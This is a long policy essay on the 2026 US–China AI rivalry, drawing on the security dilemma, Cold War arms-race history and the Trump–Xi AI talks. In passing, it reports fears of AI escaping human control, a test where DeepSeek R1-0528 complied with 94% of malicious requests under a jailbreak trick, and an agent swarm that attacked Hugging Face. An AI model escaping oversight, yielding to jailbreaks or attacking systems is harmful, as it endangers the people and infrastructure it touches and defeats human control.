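| Amodei's third step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments | The editorial quoted by The Standard accuses him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" | An offer, with conditions, becomes an exclusion |
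| Trump says "We could put guardrails", then objects to the people asking for them | Chen reports that putting guardrails in place has been Trump's solution | A possibility becomes a policy |
| The Global Times calls the essay a "Cold War playbook" | Mint attributes the charge to the foreign ministry | A newspaper's opinion becomes the government's |

The first change may be innocent, because a Chinese state newspaper can hardly print that China is an autocracy. The second is more serious. Amodei's second step does leave China out, and his third is tentative, but the editorial omits the third step entirely. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a similar complaint from China Daily, that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

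Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to an even more senior source, Xi Jinping himself. The Chinese text of Guo's answer, which the Hong Kong news service etnet printed, contains nothing like it. In a similar mistake, Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof of American technological hegemony. The ministry was more probably talking about distillation, several days before the essay appeared. Errors like these matter because a president's words are much better evidence of Chinese policy than an editorial.

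China Daily made the corresponding mistake about Americans. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had quickly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, and the paper called their support a "coordinated play" by three competing companies to blunt China's advance. As OhmyNews points out, Altman and Musk had publicly supported the slower pace but not the measures against China. Jervis would have recognised a tendency to assume central coordination both here and among the Westerners who treated an editorial as the word of Xi.

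Translation also caused trouble. The Chinese phrase rendered as "fearmongering" literally means spreading threat narratives, and Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) translates it that way into Spanish. Guo was probably objecting to the claim that China is a threat, which was part of the question, but Mint took him to be dismissing calls to slow AI down. That same day, Chinese regulators published a framework that discusses AI escaping human control, and Guo spoke of that danger himself the next day. An American who saw only the Monday reports would have thought that Beijing was scoffing at the risk and that a slowdown would therefore leave America exposed.

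### Taking the other side's perspective

An obvious remedy is for people to imagine how their country's actions look to the other side. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (World Politics, 2024). They ran parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States, and prompted some participants to take the other country's perspective. The answers in both countries were consistent with the logic of the security dilemma.

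Perspective-taking helped less than scholars of international relations had claimed, and it could even backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their identity or goals. This makes sense, because someone who imagines a rival's perspective may find an intention to win as well as fear. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, tried the exercise in the article that Sputnik reprinted, and it made him think worse of Americans. He concluded that they expect other countries to push them down because that is what Americans would do in their place.

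The participants were ordinary citizens and were not judging AI policy. Officials know more than the public, but their careers and budgets depend on the rivalry, so there is little reason to expect the exercise to work better on them. The experiments still cast doubt on the hope that explaining Beijing's fears to Americans, or American fears to Beijing, will calm anyone by itself.

### Who gains from the race story in America

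Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim have studied how American technology companies use the story of a race with China. Lu's Transformer article, based largely on that study, shows that the story has been used to argue against many different rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators who were considering limits on technologies such as facial recognition that America would fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and give competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

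Others have used the story to ask for money. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI called for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China and won large defence contracts. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in the energy companies, chips and data centres that his argument would make more valuable. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

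Anthropic also has a commercial stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it is winning the commercial AI race and preparing to go public. In the Global Times, Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who has applied the security dilemma to AI, pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-source models and that restrictions on Chinese companies would protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose product seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value. The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile* quotes Liu as saying that the China threat also serves American geopolitics.

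These examples show that people who tell the story often profit from it, but not that profit is why Americans believe it. The study deliberately covered companies, so it could not show how many people with nothing to sell share the fear.

### Who gains from it in China

Chinese interests are harder to trace, because companies lobby in private and a censored press doesn't investigate ministries. Huawei and Cambricon are still easy to identify among the winners, since they sell chips to customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. The finance ministry's proposed advantage for domestic products would bring them more government orders, and such favours are easier to justify the more hostile Washington looks.

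Security officials gain authority. Infobae reports that Chen Yixin called for more supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure, and civilian and military uses of AI. His ministry would presumably do some of this supervision. Zeng's articles show that military engineers seeking money for AI have also long been able to cite the Americans as a reason to fund it.

China's state press used the September exchange to advertise Chinese models. The Global Times mentioned that people had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, and China Daily praised DeepSeek and Kimi K3 for working well at a low price. Chinese companies have a market to defend. In the first week of September, their models handled 56.72 trillion of the 115 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.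 A developer who thinks American companies want a monopoly has one more reason to choose a Chinese model.

American talk of a race also hurts some people in China. Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One participant's remark is thin evidence, but it suggests that American words can weaken the Chinese officials and scientists who would be most willing to slow down, even if the leadership's view of America doesn't change. Americans then observe that China isn't slowing down.

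### An interested party can still be right

If Amodei stands to gain from chip controls, his readers should check his argument more carefully, but Anthropic's financial interest doesn't refute it. The Global Times also has a strong motive to accuse Americans of containment, and Amodei's own words support the accusation.

Companies' financial interests also conflict. Anthropic supports chip controls and says they are how America wins. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies would earn more if Washington adopted their policy. Still, funding may reveal little about an argument. Transformer, whose article criticises the Biden administration's approach, discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at two of the research organisations that helped to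 shape that approach.

A claim deserves more trust when the person making it gives something up. Amodei's essay is mixed on this count. The restrictions on China would help his company, and so might an agreed speed limit that kept its competitors behind it. But giving outside evaluators employee-like access is a burden and carries some risk of embarrassment, and Anthropic took it on before anyone else had agreed to.

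Bauschard has no AI company to protect, and he agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining how a better model would lead to military domination. Drones need factories, minerals, engineers and energy as well as software. He also notes that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei has a partial answer, since he expects careless Chinese projects to run that risk too, but he still needs to explain the rest, regardless of Anthropic's commercial interests.

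## What earlier bids for decisive advantage did to the rival

American and Chinese officials can only guess at each other's reasons for developing AI. Historians can check such guesses for some older contests, because archives have opened and participants have written memoirs. Under the spiral model, a bid for superiority should make the rival arm faster, and restraint should calm it. Under the deterrence model, the rival would arm anyway and take advantage of restraint. The United States sought superiority with the hydrogen bomb and with two generations of missile defence. It tried restraint in 1969, when it gave up biological weapons.

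### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing the "Super", a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

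Eight members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (1949) met that October under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it, and hoped to provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite all nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

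The majority did not rely on Soviet goodwill. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians used theirs, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. In the same report, the members asked for more work on battlefield atomic weapons and said they were not satisfied with how much bomb material was being produced. A Soviet leader who saw all these recommendations together might not have viewed them as restraint.

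Truman rejected advice against building the hydrogen bomb and announced on January 31, 1950, that work on it would continue. The Soviet Union had already begun its own study. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm received orders in June 1948 to help find out whether one was feasible, and he brought in several students, including Andrei Sakharov. Soviet leaders also knew the Americans had been thinking about the weapon for years, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed them early American ideas.

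Truman's announcement of the hydrogen bomb program probably hurried the Soviet Union. Within a month, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build a hydrogen bomb, which they had mainly been studying until then. The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a similar design three years later.

Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design the Soviet weapon, dismissed the committee's hope in his memoirs. He thought Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on either way. Sakharov had worked for these people, and in an account printed by The New York Review of Books he describes the men who controlled the project as talented but cynical. He recalls that Beria, who headed it until 1953, also ruled over millions of slave labourers.

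Sakharov knew the project well, but his judgment calls for some caution because he did not take part in Stalin's decisions. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* also reports that he was convinced all his life that his work on nuclear weapons had been necessary. His belief that Stalin would have built the bomb anyway fits easily with that conviction.

The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concludes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that following Oppenheimer's advice to wait would almost certainly not have led to disaster. Soviet scientists would probably have taken longer to find a better design without a large American explosion to show them that one existed. York and Sakharov may both be right, because restraint can be safe for the country that practises it even if its rival doesn't reciprocate.

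The case mostly supports the deterrence model, since the Soviet programme began before the American decision and would probably have survived an American refusal. However, Soviet leaders had started their whole nuclear effort to counter American nuclear power. By 1950 the two sides had been reacting to each other for five years, so it was late for one side to set an example of restraint.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

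On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced a research programme to shoot down ballistic missiles, partly from space. It was officially the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but nearly everyone called it Star Wars. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* criticizes most writing about SDI's effects for relying on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses Soviet ones, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990.

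Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. A shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. The accusation was reasonable by American standards, because American intelligence analysts used the same logic that year to assess Soviet missile defences.

At first the Soviet government did little except protest. For the third quarter of 1983, Kataev's notes list about 20 meetings of the commission that ran the military industry, and none dealt with Reagan's plan. Another group, led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

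The Soviet defence industry asked for its own version of SDI anyway. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes, one for missile defence from the ground and one for weapons in space. They were meant to give the country the technical means for a layered defence by 1995 in case it needed one, but the government did not commit to deploying anything. Most of the projects were older than SDI. The Skif space laser, for example, dated from 1976. The ministries probably hoped that presenting their old projects as an answer to the Americans would make their funding more secure.

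Soviet leaders lost interest within two years. In October 1986, two days after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree at their Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile shield. By July 1987 the military and industry had a list of countermeasures. Missiles could burn out sooner, leaving less time to hit them, or spin so that a laser could not heat one spot. They could also carry better decoys, and ground-launched rockets could attack the American satellites. Most of these used proven technology and were relatively cheap.

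Soviet leaders effectively stopped insisting on limits to SDI once they were confident they could get through the shield, and in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Skif had meanwhile become an embarrassment. The Soviet government cancelled Skif's weapons experiments before the spacecraft's launch in May 1987, a software error kept it from reaching orbit, and work on its successor stopped by September.

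Many Americans believe that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) forced Moscow to make concessions by confronting it with a race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Supporters of this view can point to the deep cuts in offensive weapons that the Soviet side offered at Reykjavik, but it withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI.

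Podvig finds no sign that Soviet leaders planned to trade missiles for such limits. He also doesn't think the response strained the Soviet economy, since few of the projects were new and most never got past the planning stage. Kataev's papers are one official's collection and can't show everything Gorbachev thought, but they are much better evidence than the recollections of Americans who worked on SDI.

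The case partly supports the spiral model. An American programme that Reagan described as purely defensive frightened Soviet leaders and helped those among them who wanted confrontation. It also led Soviet engineers to improve the missiles it was supposed to make useless. One project from those years, a gliding warhead that could evade defences, flew again in 2004 as part of Russia's response to a later American system. But the spiral slowed when Soviet leaders learned that they could counter the programme cheaply, and when arms talks gave them something to lose by building more.

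### Missile defence and China's silos

The American missile defence system that Russia was responding to in 2004 also worried China. In 2002 President George W. Bush had withdrawn the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences for 30 years. China had far fewer missiles than Russia, so a modest defence system threatened China's ability to retaliate more than Russia's.

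*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. Since March 2020 China has been building three fields in its northern deserts with 320 silos for long-range missiles, and 30 silos elsewhere. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It once projected about 1,500 by 2035, which would be less than half the current American stockpile, but it has left that figure out of its recent reports.

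All these numbers are uncertain. China has never disclosed how many warheads it has, and it stores nearly all of them separately from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's total only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos, but commercial satellite images show no widespread loading. American forecasts have also been much too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected over 460 by 2020, about twice the actual number.

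The usual explanation is that China is protecting its ability to strike back. The silos are deep inside the country, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, and an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of them. The political scientists Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan argued in 2023 that Chinese strategists were responding to American advances, including missile defence and precise conventional weapons.

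Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that American weapons are the main cause. Tong Zhao, who used to work in Beijing for the Carnegie Endowment, gives four reasons:

- China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Reagan announced SDI or after Bush left the treaty. American improvements since then have been gradual.
- Silos are a poor answer to missile defence. Decoys, manoeuvring missiles or routes that American radars cover badly would be more cost-effective.
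- Senior Chinese experts, some of them in the military, were saying shortly before foreigners discovered the silos that China's deterrent was still largely credible.
- The Chinese government first kept silent about the silos and then denied a significant expansion, while state media called them windmills. If American weapons were to blame, Beijing had every reason to say so.

The second reason is the strongest, but it applies only to missile defence. Zhao accepts that large numbers of silos can help against a disarming first strike, so China may fear American attack more than American interceptors. The first reason is weaker. China was much poorer in 1983 and 2002, and its leaders had put economic growth ahead of the armed forces, so it could have had the same fear for decades before it could afford a large response. The silence is also ambiguous, because Zhao says Beijing denied the build-up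 partly to deflect foreign pressure and gain time.

Zhao's own explanation is political. Chinese leaders since Mao have valued nuclear weapons for the status they bring, and Xi Jinping also expects them to make Washington more cautious toward China. Xi told the missile force to become "powerful" in December 2012, soon after he took office and before relations with the United States collapsed. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that China faced its worst international environment since 1989 and should prepare for armed confrontation. In March 2021 Xi told the armed forces to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence. Zhao adds that tighter American export controls have since deepened Beijing's fear that Washington wants to deny China's right to develop.

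Zhao calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy that Xi did much to bring about. Xi expected Western hostility as China grew, so he tightened control at home and became more assertive abroad. China's actions in Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the South China Sea alarmed Western governments, and Xi took their alarm as proof that he had been right.

Some of the expansion may have no clear strategy behind it. Xi gives general instructions, officials compete to exceed them, and experts who might object have lost influence. In *What Are China's Nuclear Weapons For?*, an exchange published by APLN, a network of Asian and Pacific security specialists, Zhao disagrees with the scholar Ashley Tellis, who believes China has thought its nuclear goals through carefully. If Zhao is right, American analysts who look for a precise purpose in each new silo may be inferring plans that don't exist.

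The case fits neither model neatly, because Xi seems both frightened and ambitious. Zhao thinks fear and ambition go together, since a leader who trusts only power will want more of it to feel safe. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, a May 2026 summary of a more recent essay by Zhao, attributes the build-up largely to a belief that Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness, which is the deterrence model as seen from Beijing. A government that believes this will build in response to American strength, and will take any American restraint as a sign that building worked.

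### The renunciation of biological weapons

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg) calls the decision highly unusual and unanticipated. The army carried out the decision, destroying its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converting the facilities to other uses.

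The first results were what Oppenheimer's committee had hoped for in 1949. In 1971, the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

The Soviet government then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed weapons in pharmaceutical and research institutes. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the leak only in 1992.

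Soviet leaders may not have believed that the Americans had disarmed, which complicates what looks like the clearest evidence for the deterrence model, a case where one side disarmed and the other took advantage. The treaty had no inspection system, and the United States kept a defensive research programme, which is hard to tell from an offensive one. American intelligence also undermined Washington's public restraint. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has described how double agents, including the Soviet general Dmitri Polyakov, gave Moscow false information that the United States still had a secret weapons programme.

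Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, believed the United States had a biological weapons programme until he toured the former American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. His story suggests that at least some of the people doing the work sincerely feared the Americans. But fear doesn't explain the whole Soviet programme. Biologists also had reason to promote it because military money could help a science that had fallen far behind the West, and some generals wanted the weapons for their own sake. No available document shows how much the false reports influenced the leadership.

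The case is therefore a poor test of what honest restraint would have done. It is better evidence that a pledge without inspection can fail even when one side keeps it. Fermi and Rabi had expected to detect a hydrogen bomb test from abroad, but a fermenter growing anthrax gives no such signal. The United States could still tolerate the failure because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon's advisers had counted on this deterrent, and York later argued similarly that atomic bombs would have offset the risk of delaying the Super.

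### How far the comparison with AI goes

A president could decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and there was no market for it. The General Advisory Committee could recommend giving it up partly because it had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". Private companies build most frontier AI, sell it to millions of customers and would want to improve it even if the Pentagon lost interest. Governments that held AI back would give up medical research and better software as well as weapons. Because AI has these civilian uses, a stronger model from a Chinese company is much weaker evidence of hostile intent than a new missile silo.

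AI is also harder to count than nuclear missiles. Satellites can find silos, although analysts disagree about how many contain missiles. A large data centre is just as visible, but satellite images don't show what it is used for, and its owner can copy the finished model in secret. In this respect AI is more like biological weapons than nuclear ones, and an AI pledge without inspection could fail as the biological weapons pledge did.

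The biggest difference between the hydrogen bomb and frontier AI is how predictable their effects are. In 1949, scientists were unsure whether the hydrogen bomb would work, but they could predict the destruction it would cause. Frontier AI already works, but nobody has shown that it could let one country control another that has nuclear weapons.

This uncertainty is the main reason SDI is the closest parallel to the present. Reagan's programme also promised an escape from vulnerability through technology that did not yet exist, and Soviet experts doubted that it would arrive soon. In both countries, people seeking funding cited the other side's programme. The Soviet government began by copying the Americans and then chose cheaper ways to reduce their advantage. China has so far made a similar choice, putting more effort into replacing American chips and spreading inexpensive models than into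 a state project to build superintelligence.

China's nuclear build-up involves the same two governments as the AI rivalry and is a better guide to how Xi thinks than the hydrogen bomb is. But it concerns weapons whose effects everyone understands and whose only use is to threaten or kill. If AI turned out to be as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, the hydrogen bomb would be the closer comparison, and Sakharov's view of Stalin would be a bad sign.

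Soviet leaders in the 1980s also had two advantages that Chinese leaders may lack. They could work out from the physics of missiles how to defeat a shield, whereas nobody knows what would reliably counter a much more capable AI. They also gained an alternative to the defence industry's plans, though only after approving those plans in July 1985. Reagan and Gorbachev relaunched the arms control dialogue at their Geneva summit that November, and Podvig thinks this dialogue, though often difficult, let Soviet leaders develop a less confrontational course.

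## Whether promises and agreements can reassure either side

Arms talks helped Soviet leaders find a less confrontational course in the 1980s, and in 2026 the American and Chinese governments began talking about AI again. But a promise of restraint doesn't help a rival tell whether a government only wants safety or plans to dominate. A government that planned to dominate would make the same promise, hoping its rival would relax in the meantime.

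A state can help reassure a rival by sending a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to perform. Charles Glaser argued in the 1990s that states can send such signals through their military policy, by accepting arms control, preferring defensive forces, or holding back without waiting for the rival to do the same. Andrew Kydd used costly signals to explain how the Cold War ended. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw from eastern Europe thousands of tanks that a leader planning to invade western Europe would have kept.

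A sacrifice is a useful signal of restraint only if a security seeker would make it and an ambitious state would not. In the invented payoffs used earlier, a security seeker values mutual restraint at 4 and a mutual race at 2, so it gains 2 if a signal persuades its rival to stop racing. An ambitious state that values racing alone at 5 gains 3 if it can trick its rival into stopping. If sending the signal reduced each state's payoff by 2.5, only the ambitious state would send it. A useful signal therefore has to reduce the ambitious state's payoff by more than 3 and the security seeker's by less than 2. In practice, it usually has to take away some of the sender's ability to race alone.

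### What could count as a costly signal in AI

| Signal | Cost to a state seeking dominance | What a peaceful state would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Verified limits on computing power | It can't train the model that was supposed to make it dominant | Progress in medicine and business as well as in weapons |
| Outside inspectors | They may discover a secret project | Trade secrets, and information useful for sabotage |
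| Shared benefits | Little, if it can withdraw them later | Little for medicines, a great deal for the models themselves |
| Sales of the best chips | Its rival may catch up | Computing power that it can't take back |
| Published limits on military use | Almost nothing, unless someone can check | Speed in battle, if only one side keeps its word |

Verified limits on computing power would be the most informative of these and probably the hardest to arrange. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing, which would put them in a good position to steal the model. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much openness in the near term, so he would begin with less sensitive subjects. This is practical advice,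 but a hostile state has the least to hide on those subjects, so cooperating on them would reveal the least about its intentions.

Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees is the closest anyone has come to offering an inspection. But it is a safety measure, and Beijing would learn little from it unless Chinese officials trusted the evaluators and heard what they found.

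A promise not to use AI to hunt for submarines and mobile missiles would matter more to China's nuclear strategists than any other limit. Nobody has proposed a convincing way to verify such a promise, because the software could run on almost any military computer. The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 showed that a pledge without inspection can fail even when one side keeps it.

### Terms from the stronger side

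Neither Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference nor Amodei's offer of shared benefits is a costly signal, because the democracies would not have to give anything up until after they had won. A country that wanted permanent dominance could make the same offers today and withdraw them later.

Anthropic argues that the prospects for productive engagement with China are best when the United States has a large advantage. One reason it gives is that when American and Chinese laboratories are closely matched, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The other is that a lead increases America's ability to influence AI safety in China and elsewhere.

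Both reasons have some force. A government that feels secure can safely be generous, and one that is far behind may want an agreement badly. But a large lead might get Chinese officials to sign an agreement without reassuring them, and might make them more afraid of what the Americans would ask for next. Xiao Qian writes that China sees American controls as an attempt to preserve hegemony, and she is objecting to a relationship in which Washington decides what China may have. Generous terms would not remove that objection if Washington still set them.

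The closest precedent for an offer from strength is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once a system of control was working. The Soviet government refused because it would have had to accept inspection and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The two countries signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. This is only one case, and Stalin might have refused any plan, but it casts doubt on the claim that offers from strength work best.

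According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Their reasoning resembles Anthropic's theory that one side's strength brings the other to negotiate. If each side believes this about its own strength, each has a reason to get stronger before it concedes anything.

### What China offers

China's most substantial offer is its open models, which anyone can download and run. Giving away a model is irreversible and would be foolish for a state that hoped to dominate through a secret technical lead, so open models are real evidence that China is not pursuing one. But releasing them also helps companies that are behind to win customers, so a China that sought dominance would have released them too. The evidence may also be getting weaker, since Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to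 be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves, and in July regulators were considering limits on foreign access.

Americans who distrust the offer point to the Chinese models' weak safeguards. Anthropic cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Users can also remove any safeguards an open model has. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, cheap Chinese models and data centres give Beijing significant influence over the markets that adopt them. China has a similar complaint about American technology, and Anthropic itself recommends "locking in trusted American infrastructure" abroad.

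In July 2026 China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presents as a way to give poorer countries a say in how the world governs AI. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at its Shanghai conference that month. Poorer countries may gain a good deal from this. But the organisation is a weak signal to Washington, because a state seeking influence gives up very little by founding one and may gain more influence. China could strengthen the signal by accepting binding rules, or inspections of its own laboratories, that other members could enforce.

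In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao writes that when trust is this low, even well-intentioned proposals look like moves in the competition. She recommends small practical steps rather than grand bargains. These steps include exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises on AI failures and agreement on terminology.

### Beijing, May 2026

Before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese officials had held one government meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Trump's visit restarted the process. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, farm goods and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed on talks about AI between the two governments, according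 to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. The two governments can easily agree on this because neither wants terrorists to have powerful models, but their agreement doesn't show what they intend to do to each other.

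The White House adopted Xi's new phrase for the relationship, "strategic stability". The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) took this as a sign that the administration was incorporating Xi's view of the relationship. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Xi appeared to be emphasizing stability to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. That may well be true, but a China that wanted only safety would also want time and fewer controls, so this motive doesn't show whether China is seeking safety or dominance.

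### Washington, September 2026

The two governments issued almost identical texts after Xi's visit to Washington in September, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says both leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

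The leaders differed more in their stated purpose. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. He also told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). An American official would probably have taken this as a request to relax the chip controls.

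An incident channel is a poor test of intentions, because even a state planning to dominate would be happy to have one. It could still prevent a disaster. Xiao warns that people may mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack, and that AI works so fast that officials will have little time to find out which it was. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, Beijing would urgently need an explanation from Washington that it could believe. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

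### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 19, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails, chips, military AI or whether the exchange due in November had taken place.

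On November 20, Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The day before, Trump had told a gathering in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may accept limits that he negotiates with Xi while rejecting limits from anyone else. But Beijing had asked in September for the United Nations to play the main role.

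Bessent gave the most specific account, telling CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records that he first spoke of "any military decisions" and later in the interview of "major military actions". Only the first wording would rule out a drone choosing its own target in a small raid.

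Trump and Bessent may have described the meeting accurately despite the gaps in the Chinese account, since official Chinese summaries are short and Xi had already accepted human control of nuclear weapons in 2024. But it would be hard to show that Beijing had broken a promise it never published. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found that the White House had not released its own account of the meeting either. As of November 21, neither government had published a text of the guardrails or of the military pledge.

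A published text would help, but a government could still make the military pledge without intending to keep it, because nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer considered a target or simply approved what the software suggested. Sun's more useful idea is to divide nuclear command into separate steps and agree where AI would be unacceptable. He thinks a complete ban is unrealistic. Even without inspections, talks about these steps would let each side learn which uses of AI the other fears most.

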